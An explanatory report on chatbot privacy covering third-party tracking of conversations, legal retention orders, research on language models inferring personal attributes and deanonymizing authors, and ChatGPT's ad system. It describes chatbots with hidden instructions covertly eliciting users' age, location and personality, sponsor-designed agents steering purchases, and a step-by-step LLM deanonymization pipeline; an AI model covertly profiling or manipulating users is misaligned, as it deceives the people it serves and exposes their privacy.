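A chatbot's web page, like most commercial web pages, contains code from other companies. Some of it counts visitors, some runs the customer-support window, and some reports to an advertising network that a particular browser has visited. Such code was written for public pages, but on a chatbot's site it runs on the same page as a private conversation.

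In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) opened new accounts on 20 popular chatbots, typed "pregnancy test near me" into each, and recorded everything the browser sent until the chatbot had finished replying. They then searched the traffic for the prompt, parts of the reply, the conversation's web address, and the account's name and email address, including encoded and scrambled versions. They used Chrome, which at the time didn't block trackers as Safari and Firefox do, so people using other browsers may have been less exposed.

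Of the 20 chatbots, 17 contacted at least one third party, meaning a company other than the operator. The exceptions were Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai, though only Duck.ai is a meaningful one. Gemini, for example, sent data to Google Analytics, which the researchers didn't count as a third party because Google owns both.

The most revealing route was session replay, which records what a page shows and what the visitor does on it so that the site's designers can replay visits and see where people get stuck. On a chatbot's page, the recording includes the conversation. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn all sent Microsoft's replay service, Clarity, the exact prompt and readable parts of the answer. Clarity also received the user's name and email address because they appeared on the screen. Microsoft's own Copilot uses Clarity too, but the researchers saw only message identifiers in that traffic and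 no readable text.

Page titles revealed less, but they did so on better-known services. Claude, Gemini, Kimi, Manus and Genspark put the prompt or a keyword from it, such as "pregnancy", in the title that appears on the browser tab. Trackers and support tools routinely collect titles, since on an ordinary site a title only shows which article someone is reading. Google's advertising service DoubleClick received Kimi's titles, and Intercom, a company that runs customer-support windows, received Claude's and Manus's. Genspark also displayed a Google map with its answer and included the full prompt in the map request, so Google received the question that way too.

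The most common route to third parties was the conversation's web address. Most chatbots give each conversation a unique address containing a long identifier, and 15 of the 20 sent the address or the identifier to a third party. SeaArt sent it to 12 destinations, including Facebook, TikTok and Yandex. The identifier lets the recipient recognise the same conversation again, but the recipient could read the text only if anyone with the link can open the page without logging in.

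Some chatbots also sent data that identified the user. On Claude and Mistral, Intercom received the user's name and email address as soon as the chat page loaded, even if the user never used the support window. Perplexity and SeaArt sent hashed email addresses to marketing companies. Hashing turns an address into a string of characters that is hard to reverse. But the same address always produces the same string, so a company that receives it from both a chatbot and a shoe shop can tell that they share a customer.

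Jazlan and colleagues could measure what the chatbots sent, but not what the recipients did with it. Some recipients, such as Intercom, work for the operator and may have no other use for the data. The researchers also gave each chatbot only one short prompt, so longer conversations might expose more. The three services that passed on readable conversations were far from the largest in the sample. The only part of the ChatGPT conversation that the researchers found going to a third party was an identifier.

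All 20 operators mention data sharing in their privacy policies, but eight don't name the recipients that the researchers observed. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn name several recipients but not Clarity, the one that received the conversation.

Seven of the chatbots offered a private or temporary mode, and in that mode the researchers found no conversation content or identity data going to third parties. Datadog, Mapbox and Google were the only outside companies that still received any traffic. This is encouraging, but the researchers began recording when they opened the private chat, so they did not capture anything the page had sent while it first loaded in normal mode. Also, none of the three chatbots that sent readable text to Clarity has a private mode.

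### Data from outside the chat

Operators increasingly ask for data that users never typed into the chatbot. In August 2026 OpenAI announced Computer History, which lets ChatGPT keep a record of the apps and websites a person uses on a Mac. According to TweakTown, it logs clicks, keystrokes and switches between apps, but takes no screenshots and ignores private browsing. Kaspersky's *Dear diary* explains that it also reads the text on the screen through Apple's accessibility features, and that some of the data goes to OpenAI's servers. The feature is off by default, and users choose which apps and sites to include.

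OpenAI's web browser, Atlas, can also summarise the pages a person visits and turn the summaries into memories. OpenAI says it deletes the page contents straight after summarising them and the summaries within seven days, but it keeps the memories, which the user can manage.

In the summer of 2026, Google also said it would train its AI systems on photos and other material that people upload through Search unless they opt out, Axios reported. A photo of a rash, uploaded to find out what it is, could therefore become training data. Deleting the upload disconnects it from the account, but Google may keep an anonymised copy in its training systems for up to four years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google wants to train its AI on your search history*.

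People choose to turn on Computer History, presumably because they want ChatGPT to know what they were working on. Google's change applies to everyone who had the relevant history setting on and didn't notice. This difference matters for consent, but in both cases the company learns things that the user never chose to tell a chatbot.

### Shared links, bugs and leaks

Some conversations have become public because users shared them. ChatGPT can turn a conversation into a web page that anyone with the link can open. In 2025 the sharing menu also had a box that made the page visible to search engines, and private-sounding conversations began to appear in Google results. Many people who ticked the box probably did not understand what it did. OpenAI removed the option after a public outcry. King and colleagues found that Amazon also let search engines index shared Nova chats. The user's name was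 removed, but the details in a conversation about improving a CV may still identify the user.

The best-documented breach at a large chatbot service happened in March 2023, when OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. A bug in open-source software that ChatGPT used to fetch stored data quickly caused the leak. OpenAI said that someone else might also have seen the first message of a new conversation. The bug may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during one nine-hour period. The breach was accidental, and most of the exposed chat data was titles, but a title such as "Telling my boss I'm pregnant" can reveal private information on its own.

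Copies on the user's own computer are another weak point. Peters reported in 2024, in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Mac app was storing conversations in plain text*, that anyone with access to the computer could easily find and read the chats. There was no sign that anyone had exploited this security flaw, and OpenAI responded by encrypting the files. Two years later, TweakTown found that Computer History also stores its memory files as unencrypted text.

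### Courts and investigators

A court can order an operator to hand over anything it stores. OpenAI says in its privacy policy that it may share personal data to meet a legal obligation, and that a lawful subpoena (a formal demand for evidence) can require it to keep data it would otherwise delete. Google similarly reserves the right to process Gemini data in response to legal requests.

A lawsuit can require a chatbot operator to keep conversations that users have deleted. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's records as evidence of how often it reproduced the newspaper's articles. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output that it would normally have erased. For several months, OpenAI therefore kept deleted conversations and temporary chats on its servers, except those of Enterprise and Edu customers.

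OpenAI objected, calling the demand "sweeping and unnecessary". Its duty to keep new conversations ended on September 26, 2025, and it went back to deleting them within 30 days, but it still held the conversations it had already set aside. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could open these, and only to meet legal obligations, and that it was not giving them to the *Times* or the court "at this time".

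In November 2025 Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper and the other plaintiffs a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The users in the sample had no part in the lawsuit. The judges considered the removal of identifying details and a court order on confidentiality enough protection. That may be right for most of the conversations, but a conversation can identify its author even without a name, as Meta's contractors found.

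An operator's promise to delete chats is conditional, because a judge can order the operator to keep them without asking the users. The only data a court cannot obtain is data the operator never stored. This does not mean that courts routinely read people's chats.

### Search records and chat records compared

Search companies still see a wider range of people's online activity, because their advertising and measurement code tracks people across other companies' websites. Traffic from Kimi and Genspark shows that Google even receives data from rival chatbots. A chatbot operator without such a network sees mainly what happens in its own service.

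The data a chatbot operator sees is more detailed and more firmly tied to a person. When people search without signing in, the search company has to recognise them by cookies and similar traces. Chatbots often work without an account too, but many offer conversation history and file uploads only to people who sign in. Jazlan and colleagues point out that signing in links the data to an email address and a name, whereas an ordinary tracker might identify only a browser.

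Search engines and chatbots don't consistently differ in how long they store data. Google once kept searches indefinitely, but in 2020 it changed the default to 18 months, which is also the default for Gemini. ChatGPT conversations have no default expiry date.

The largest companies can collect both kinds of record. Google's saved history for its search services includes searches, information from sites people visit through those services, uploaded images and AI-written answers, according to Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations*. Gemini can draw on some of that history. Microsoft uses Copilot chats to personalise Bing, Edge and MSN, and uses activity on those services to personalise Copilot, unless the user turns the sharing off. OpenAI started without a search engine or an advertising network, but is now adding a browser, Computer History and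 information from advertisers about what people buy.

A company that combines browsing records with chatbot conversations can fill the gaps in each. Browsing records might show that a woman visited three pharmacies' websites and read a page about maternity leave. She could be pregnant, worried about a friend or working in human resources. Her conversation with a chatbot may explain that she is eight weeks pregnant, hasn't told her employer and is worried about money.

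## What a model can infer from a conversation

A chatbot can also infer things its user never mentions. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about an intersection on their commute where they always get stuck waiting for a hook turn. Drivers make hook turns mainly in Melbourne, and GPT-4 correctly places the writer there.

### How remarks become a profile

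A model can find clues about a user in the content of a message, such as a local traffic rule, a price in rupees or a remark that the youngest child has just started school. It can also find them in the wording, including slang, spelling and the choice of language. The model guesses by connecting these clues to background knowledge from its training text. For example, it may connect "hook turn" with Melbourne because the two terms presumably often appeared near each other in that text.

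Whoever runs the model can also have it rate its confidence in a guess. *GraphProfiler* (2026) prompts the model for one attribute at a time, with a short reason and a confidence rating from 1 to 5, or "Unknown" if the texts don't support a guess. For age, the prompt lists school and career timelines, children's ages and signs of retirement as possible clues.

A single clue is rarely conclusive, since the person waiting for a hook turn could be a visitor. But an operator that keeps months of conversations can combine the clues in them. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, built profiles this way from WildChat conversations. They cut each user's history into chunks and had a Llama model list what each chunk suggested about the user, with a reason and a confidence score. They then dropped everything that scored below 0.4 and merged the duplicates, which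 left a list of statements such as "user is a Java developer". An operator could run the same process on every account it stores.

### The first large test

Staab and colleagues gave the first large demonstration of language models inferring personal attributes from text, using 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They spent about 112 hours reading the profiles and recording what they could find on eight attributes. Nine language models then guessed the same attributes from the comments. The human readers had an advantage because they could also see which forum each comment came from and search the web.

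GPT-4 did best, with first guesses that matched 85.5% of the 1,066 labels the readers were fairly certain of. One of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of them. Its first guesses matched 97.8% of the labels for sex, 92.7% for place of birth, 91.5% for relationship status, 86.2% for location, 78.3% for age, 71.6% for occupation, 67.8% for education and 62.5% for income.

GPT-4's 85% figure covers only attributes that a human reader had managed to find, and the researchers picked Reddit forums where people were likely to reveal such things, so it doesn't show how much the model could discover about a random user. About a quarter of the labels were at the easiest of five difficulty levels, where the text often gives the answer outright. The savings in money and time may be the more important result. Staab and colleagues estimated that the models needed 1/100 of the money and 1/240 of the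 time that human readers did, which makes it practical to profile everyone instead of a few targets.

Deleting obvious details only partly prevented GPT-4 from inferring personal information. After a commercial Microsoft tool removed places, organisations, dates, ages and similar details, the model still got 55% of locations right. Its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% on the details that were easiest to infer, but only from 69.2% to 61.5% on the hardest, because the tool left slang and indirect clues in place.

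Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot with hidden instructions to find out its users' location, age and sex. For ethical reasons, they had GPT-4 play the users as well and told it not to reveal any of these details. The chatbot's guesses were right 59.2% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, who used real people, because a model playing a person may reveal more or less than a person would.

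### Inference from real chat histories

Later work studied chatbot conversations instead of Reddit. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* used conversations, some of them synthetic, and found that the first guess was right for 76.5% of 2,166 inferences. Accuracy was 80.4% for demographic and economic attributes and 74.6% for those about mental health. It rose to 94.3% with three guesses, but that many guesses make it easy to be right by chance when an attribute has only a few possible values.

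Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, used the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who had also stated their age, gender and country in a survey. They removed messages in which people explicitly described themselves (such as "as a single mother") and had a Llama model guess the surveyed traits from the remaining messages. They measured success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most members of a group and is usually right when it assigns someone to that group.

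The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always guessing the most common answer. When it inferred country or gender correctly, it typically needed no more than the first 5% of a person's messages, whereas age typically took 70%. Some of the countries were easy to infer, since Brazilians wrote in Portuguese. The paper is unclear about whether the researchers removed place names before the test, so some users may simply have mentioned their city.

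Zaman and Garimella also had Google and YouTube histories for 212 of the Indian participants, so they could compare what a model infers from the same people's chats and searches. The table gives F1 scores.

| Attribute | ChatGPT messages | Google searches | YouTube searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Gender | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Education | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
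| Monthly income | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Voting preference | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

Chats revealed more than searches about age, education and politics, but less about religion and income. The gender scores are high partly because 174 of the 212 people were men, so always guessing "man" would have scored about 0.74. With so few people, the smaller gaps between chats and searches may be due to chance. The comparison gives little evidence that chat logs are far more revealing than search logs, at least for basic demographic facts. It did not cover fears, plans or family quarrels, where chats may have a bigger advantage.

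### From a profile to a name

A few ordinary facts can be enough to single someone out. Suppose a model infers that a user lives in a town of 50,000, has an occupation held by 1 person in 500, and is of an age shared by 1 person in 80. The expected number of matching residents is

50,000 × 1/500 × 1/80 = 1.25.

The occupation narrows the town to 100 people, and the age narrows those 100 to about one. This doesn't quite identify the user, because even if the user lives in the town, about 1.25 of the other 49,999 residents would also match on average, and the chance that none of them does is only about 29%. One more clue, such as a hobby shared by 1 person in 50, would cut the expected number of other matches to 0.025 and make the user almost certainly the only match.

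Multiplying the fractions assumes that the facts are independent, meaning that people in the occupation have the same mix of ages as the whole town, but they often don't. Perhaps 1 head teacher in 20 is 52, so knowing that the user is a 52-year-old head teacher leaves five people instead of 1.25. A 26-year-old head teacher would be so rare that those two facts alone might identify them. A related fact can also add almost nothing, as when someone who already knows that a user is a head teacher learns that they have a degree.

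The operator usually has an account holder's name already, so identifying people from what they write matters more when someone uses a chatbot without signing in, or when contractors, researchers or a court receive conversations with the names removed. It would also let an operator connect a customer to posts they wrote elsewhere under a pseudonym.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates this kind of matching. A model first extracts identifying details from someone's posts. A search step then compares the resulting summary with those of thousands of candidates and returns the closest ones, and a second model picks the best fit. The system names a match only if its confidence score is high enough. The researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, among about 89,000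 candidates. The system found 45.1% of the people when the confidence threshold was set so that 99% of the matches it named were correct. An older method that compared fixed lists of attributes found 0.1%.

They also gave an AI agent with web search 338 Hacker News profiles. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. In both tests, the researchers could check the answers only because the users had linked their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed these links and the users' names beforehand. People who publish such links probably reveal more about themselves than people who want to stay hidden, so the share of users identified would probably be lower for typical pseudonymous accounts.

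Lermen and colleagues also ran a smaller test on material closer to chatbot conversations. Anthropic had published partly redacted transcripts of interviews that an AI conducted with 125 scientists. The researchers tried the agent on the 33 transcripts in which scientists discussed their past research, and judged that it identified nine scientists correctly and two wrongly. Scientists are easy to identify because a description of a project can lead straight to a published paper.

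The newest models can sometimes identify an author from a single text, without web access or a list of candidates. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, tested this way, identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had ever been public. The model also named the account behind 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year. Success depended on how much of the person's writing was in the model's training data.

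The journalist Kelsey Piper had noticed the same ability in an earlier Claude model, which identified her from 125 unpublished words. Her article in The Argument, *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, reports that the model failed to identify friends who publish little under their own names, though it sometimes named other members of their circle. She also found its explanations for correct guesses "often absolute nonsense", so the reason a model gives for an inference is poor evidence of how it made that inference. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that Tom Chivers repeated her test but used a passage from his 2019 book, which the model may have been trained on. Even a user who mentions no personal facts may be recognisable by writing style.

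### Personality is harder

Models do much worse at judging personality, which psychologists commonly describe with the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. To test a model, researchers compare its ratings with people's own answers to a questionnaire. They report a correlation, r, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they line up perfectly.

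*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested language models on 518 interviews in which American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. The highest correlation between the models' ratings and the participants' own answers on any questionnaire item was 0.27, which accounts for about 7% of the differences between people, and some correlations were negative. When the researchers sorted the scores into categories, the models agreed with the participants barely more often than chance. Yet a model that rated the same interview again usually gave nearly the same answer, and an operator could easily mistake that consistency for accuracy.

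Chatbots infer personality more accurately when they ask the right questions. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 people exchange 15 messages each with a GPT-4 chatbot. When its hidden instructions were only to be a helpful assistant, the average correlation was 0.117. It rose to 0.218 when the chatbot tried to get to know the person, and to 0.443 when it was instructed to assess their personality without letting them notice. People found the covert assessment about as pleasant and natural as the chat in which it tried to get to know them. Elicitation matters more for personality than for location or age because ordinary requests contain so little information about character.

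Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, tested a chatbot that held 20 short interviews with each participant, asking, for example, about a recent mistake and how they handled it. The correlation between its personality ratings and those from a 50-item questionnaire ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. But the study had only 33 participants, mostly young and educated. They rated the two profiles equally accurate, even though the profiles differed significantly on two of the five traits, so people can judge a profile of themselves accurate when it isn't.

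Long chat histories may reveal more about a person than a single conversation. In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) trained a smaller language model on 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people to classify each person into one of three levels for each personality trait. The model beat chance in several cases. For extraversion, its accuracy was 44% above the baseline, in relative terms, when people discussed relationships or reflected on themselves. In *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, Desmarais (2026) reports a best accuracy of 61% and adds that the researchers considered the risk to any one person small but the risk of large-scale manipulation campaigns serious.

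Location and occupation are easier to infer than personality because people mention details specific to where they live and what they do. Few people outside Melbourne complain about hook turns, and few people who aren't nurses ask how to hand over a ward at the end of a shift. A personality trait such as conscientiousness shows only as a tendency across many situations, and almost any sentence a conscientious person writes could also come from a careless one. Personality is also measured less exactly than a home city, because the score comes from a questionnaire with errors of its own.

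People also find it hard to judge personality. In *AVI-Personality* (2026), observers rated people in recorded video interviews. For four traits, their ratings correlated with the interviewees' own at between 0.22 and 0.42, even when the questions targeted those traits. The low scores in text therefore don't show that models are unusually bad at judging personality.

Users often state their goals and worries, and ChatGPT's saved memories already contain many of them. An operator that wants to steer someone may therefore not need a personality score. Knowing a user's goals and worries may or may not make persuasion stronger.

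### When the profile is wrong

Wrong inferences can also harm people, and they are more common for some groups than others. The Llama model in Zaman and Garimella's study misidentified 165 of the 360 women as men, often because they asked about programming or finance. It placed about half of the Pakistanis and a quarter of the Nigerians in other countries, usually the United States or Britain, because of their fluent English or technical skill. It got the age wrong for all 59 people aged 45 or over. If an advertising system relied on such guesses, a female engineer might never see a job advertisement aimed at women, and she would have no way of knowing why.

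Zhang and colleagues found different mistakes in the profiles they built. Human judges rejected or doubted an additional 22% of the statements when these came from real conversations instead of synthetic ones. GPT-5.4 classified 53.9% of the doubtful statements as inferring too much from thin evidence, such as concluding from one translation request that the user was learning French. It classified another 16.1% as mistaking details of the task for facts about the user. One profile credited a user with five years of marketing experience that belonged to a fictional job applicant. AOL's records of Thelma Arnold's searches could have led to much the same mistake, because she had looked up her friends' illnesses.

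Many of these errors are fixable. In a trial with 250 statements, Zhang and colleagues had a second model flag unsupported statements and sent those back for revision. This raised the share of statements that people accepted from 58% to over 90%. But a more accurate profile is also more useful for steering users.

### Can users see it coming?

*Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) found that people mostly can't tell what a language model could infer about a writer from a comment. In the study, 240 Americans read short synthetic comments, each of which gave away one of eight attributes, and were asked which attributes a model could infer. On average, they identified the right attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best with location, at 67%, and worst with occupation, at 21%. One comment, for example, suggested that the writer was a taxi driver by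 saying that people respected "me driving them around more" after the writer turned 30. Participants who used chatbots daily did no better than the rest.

The researchers then revealed the attribute and asked participants to rewrite the comment to hide it. Only 28% of their rewrites succeeded, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. Rescriber is a tool designed to remove explicit personal details. Among the comments in which it found something to change, it succeeded with 24% when it replaced the details with placeholders and 12% when it made them vaguer.

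Most participants paraphrased, which tended to leave the clue in place. Replacing the clue with something more general, deleting it or making it ambiguous worked more often. One comment said that an MBA had opened doors "career-wise & personally". One participant hid the qualification by changing "MBA" to "my degree". Another deleted "career-wise" but kept "MBA", so the qualification was still visible.

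The comments weren't the participants' own, so the participants may have tried less hard than they would to hide their own secrets. But they knew exactly which fact to hide and had only one short text to fix. A chatbot user who wants to hide their job has to guess which remarks point to it and catch them in every conversation the operator keeps.

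## How chatbot advertising uses conversations

Advertising gives an operator a direct commercial reason to use what people tell a chatbot. ChatGPT's advertising system is the best documented, because OpenAI has described it in help pages for users and advertisers and in a technical account from October 2026. But nearly all of this information comes from OpenAI, and outsiders can confirm only parts of it.

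### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

Suppose someone on the free plan asks ChatGPT to help plan a first camping trip with two children and a budget of $300. ChatGPT writes its reply as usual, while a separate system looks for an ad to put underneath. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarises the technical account, in which the process runs roughly like this:

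1. **Describing the conversation.** The system turns the conversation into search queries, perhaps "family tent under $300", and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. Texts on similar subjects get similar numbers.
2. **Retrieval.** It searches an index for ads that lie close to those numbers.
3. **Nomination.** A language model trained for this job reads the chat and puts forward candidates.
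4. **Checks.** Other programs check whether each ad is eligible, relevant and likely to interest the user. They also apply the advertiser's targeting and budget, enforce OpenAI's ad policies and remove duplicates.
5. **Auction.** An auction program picks the winner and sets the price.
6. **Display.** A last check can drop an ad that seems inappropriate or arrives too late. Otherwise the ad appears as a labelled card below the reply, with a neutral introduction by yet another model.

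Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, adds that the language model uses several turns of the conversation to interpret what the user wants. If the parent mentions the $300 budget at the start, it may therefore still affect which ad appears when they ask about rain ten messages later.

The advertising system receives information from the conversation, but OpenAI says that none passes back. It calls this promise "answer independence", meaning that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter what ChatGPT says. By default, ChatGPT can't see the ad below its reply, though a user can share the ad with it by choosing "Ask ChatGPT".

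### The auction

The advertiser version of OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* calls the auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". In this type of auction, the operator multiplies each bid by a score for how well the ad fits, and the ad with the highest result wins. The winner pays only the lowest bid that would have matched the runner-up's result. OpenAI hasn't published its formula, so the following textbook example uses invented numbers.

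Advertiser A bids $4 per click and has a relevance of 0.5. Advertiser B bids $3 and has a relevance of 0.9.

- A's score: 4 × 0.5 = 2.0
- B's score: 3 × 0.9 = 2.7

B wins despite the lower bid. To match A's score of 2.0, B would have needed to bid 2.0/0.9, or about $2.22, so that is what B pays for a click.

Personal knowledge can change which ad wins and how much the advertiser pays. If the operator remembers that the parent has been comparing A's tents for weeks, it might raise A's relevance to 0.8. A now scores 3.2 and wins, at a price of 2.7/0.8, or about $3.38, so the operator earns over a dollar more from the click. More knowledge can also lower the price. If it had raised B's relevance to 1.0 instead, B would have paid only $2.00. But a better match should attract more clicks, and an operator that charges by the click earns money only when users click.

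### What the system uses and where ads don't appear

Users can turn off ad personalisation, but this doesn't turn off the ads or stop the system from reading the current chat. The table is based on the user version of OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*.

| Information | Personalisation off | Personalisation on |
|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | Used | Used, including ChatGPT's personalised replies |
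| General location and language | Used | Used |
| Other conversations and memory | Not used | Used, unless the user turns this off separately |
| Ads the user hid or clicked | Not used | Used |
| Topics saved for advertising | Not used | Used |

ChatGPT's ads depend on the current conversation and not on past chats or memories only when personalisation is off or where OpenAI doesn't offer it. The company left personalised ads out of its initial plans for the European Economic Area and Switzerland. Some news reports have confused the two settings. For example, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the ads don't depend on past chats or memories.

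Ads appear on the Free plan and on Go, a cheaper subscription that cost $8 a month when it launched in the United States. The more expensive Plus and Pro plans have no ads, and neither do business and education accounts. Free users can avoid ads by accepting fewer messages and giving up some tools, such as image generation. Temporary chats have no ads either.

OpenAI doesn't show ads on accounts it identifies as belonging to someone under 18. To identify these accounts, it uses the stated age and also profiles users of all ages, predicting whether they are under 18 from details such as how old the account is, when they use it and what they discuss.

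The company says that ads cannot appear near sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health and politics, and it doesn't accept political advertising. This rule covers where ads appear, but the company does not say on its help page whether a health problem saved in memory could influence an ad next to a later chat about office chairs, for example.

Advertisers receive totals such as views, clicks and purchases. According to OpenAI, they never receive chats, memories, names, email addresses, precise locations or IP addresses. They can still infer something about a person who clicks. An advertiser can supply "context hints", which describe conversations where its product may be relevant, and can tag the link so that its own website recognises visitors from that campaign. A lender that writes a hint about people behind on their rent can guess that a visitor from that ad has probably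 discussed rent arrears. The guess may be wrong, because OpenAI treats hints as guidance rather than exact rules.

### From a small test to a large advertising business

OpenAI was cautious about advertising at first. In May 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called ads "a last resort", according to Windpress' *AI enters the auction* (2026). OpenAI announced a US test of ads on January 16, 2026 (Willison, 2026) and began it on February 9. The system then grew quickly.

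| Feature | February 2026 test | By October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | United States | 89 |
| Audience | Signed-in adults on Free and Go | Free and Go users, and some people who are not signed in |
| What advertisers pay for | Views | Views or clicks, with the option to aim for purchases |
| Minimum spending | $50,000 | None |
| Targeting | Topic of the chat, past chats, reactions to ads | Also location and advertisers' own customer lists |
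| Format | Card below the reply | Also ads during image generation, and Sponsored Agents in a US test |

The change in pricing affects OpenAI's incentives most directly. The Next Web (2026) reported an early price of $60 per thousand views, or 6 cents each time an ad appeared, whether or not anyone noticed it. In May, OpenAI added the option to pay per click, and it now suggests that advertisers start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. At those prices, OpenAI needs 12 to 20 clicks to earn what a thousand views once brought in, so its income from these ads depends on getting users to click.

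Advertisers can also ask the system to look for people who are likely to buy or sign up, though in the standard version they still pay for clicks. OpenAI needs information from the advertiser to learn who bought something, and *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two tools for sending it. The "pixel" is code on the advertiser's website that reports what visitors do, and the Conversions API sends such reports to OpenAI through a direct software connection. OpenAI said that by the end of August, most campaigns paid for clicks or aimed at outcomes.

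The rules on subject matter have loosened as well. OpenAI originally kept ads away from "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics" (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). The current help page refers to "personal health", which may allow ads beside general health questions. It also lets some health and financial companies advertise if they meet strict criteria. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to the ad rules between March and August.

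OpenAI has also taken a larger role in making ads. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reports that OpenAI may now change an advertiser's headline or link, resize its images, or translate its text to make an ad more relevant. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports agreements with two companies whose software places ads across many websites. OpenAI's system still controls which ads appear.

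### Uploaded customer lists

Advertisers can also target people whose details they already have. In October 2026 the news site 404 Media bought ads in ChatGPT and found that it could upload a list of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers. OpenAI matches the list against its users, and the advertiser can then target the people who match, bid more or less for them, or exclude them.

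According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026), the report found that advertisers need a list of more than 25,000 entries to target people and can use a shorter list only to exclude them. OpenAI's spokesperson described a stricter rule, under which at least 25,000 people must match. They also said that advertisers can't see who matched and that OpenAI usually deletes the file within 24 hours.

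The minimum makes it hard to single out one person, and 404 Media acknowledged that such lists are fairly standard in online advertising. Users still need to know about them, because OpenAI's help page says that ads rely on information that "stays within ChatGPT", while a customer list comes from outside it. The page mentions advertisers' "targeting selections" without explaining that these can include a user's phone number. A shop could, for example, bid more to reach past customers, and ChatGPT's system could show one of them the shop's ad while they are discussing a purchase.

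### Sponsored Agents

In September 2026 OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents with selected advertisers in the United States. A Sponsored Agent is a chatbot that represents a business inside ChatGPT. Users who click an ad enter a labelled conversation where they can explain what matters to them, ask follow-up questions and then follow a link to the company's website (Schwartz, 2026, *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*). OpenAI says this conversation is separate from the original chat and distinct from "ChatGPT's independent answers".

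Shopifreaks' *OpenAI tests a ChatGPT ad format where the click opens a conversation* (2026) described the setup in August, after Juozas Kaziukenas found the option in the advertising software. OpenAI first reads the advertiser's website and builds a profile of the business, including the questions customers tend to ask. The advertiser then adds its own instructions, a list of products, connections to live data and forms that collect potential customers' details.

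An ad card gives the advertiser a headline, a picture and a few words. The user can ignore it, and the answer above it is still ChatGPT's own. In a Sponsored Agent, the advertiser's instructions shape the agent's answers. The agent can respond to an objection, leave out a competitor's product or ask the parent with the $300 budget whether they could spend a little more. OpenAI can therefore keep its promise that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers while hosting a conversation that a sponsor designed to sell something.

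OpenAI says that when a user messages an advertiser through an ad, the advertiser sees only those messages and not the earlier chat. But an agent that asks friendly questions may get the user to repeat much of what they said in that chat, as the experiment by Zhan and colleagues suggests.

Users choose to open a Sponsored Agent and can see a label, so hidden influence is less likely than in an ordinary reply. People can also talk to an agent without assuming that it is impartial, as they do with shop assistants. But the agent is in the same app that people use for personal help, such as writing a difficult letter to a landlord, so some of their trust in ChatGPT may carry over to it.

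Nobody seems to have published an independent test of how these agents behave. The advertising firm Smartly says that a similar format on Meta's platforms drives five times more sales than Meta's basic ads, according to eMarketer's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future*. That figure explains why advertisers are interested, but it is weak evidence of how persuasive the conversation is, because Smartly sells the format and people who choose to chat with a shopping agent may already be closer to buying.

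### What other operators do

Meta announced that it would use people's text and voice conversations with its AI tools to choose ads on its social networks, according to *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026). The plan excluded users in the EU, the UK and South Korea. Someone who asks Meta AI about camping could later see an ad for a tent on Instagram and may not connect it with that conversation. ChatGPT users can usually guess why they see an ad, because it appears below the related conversation.

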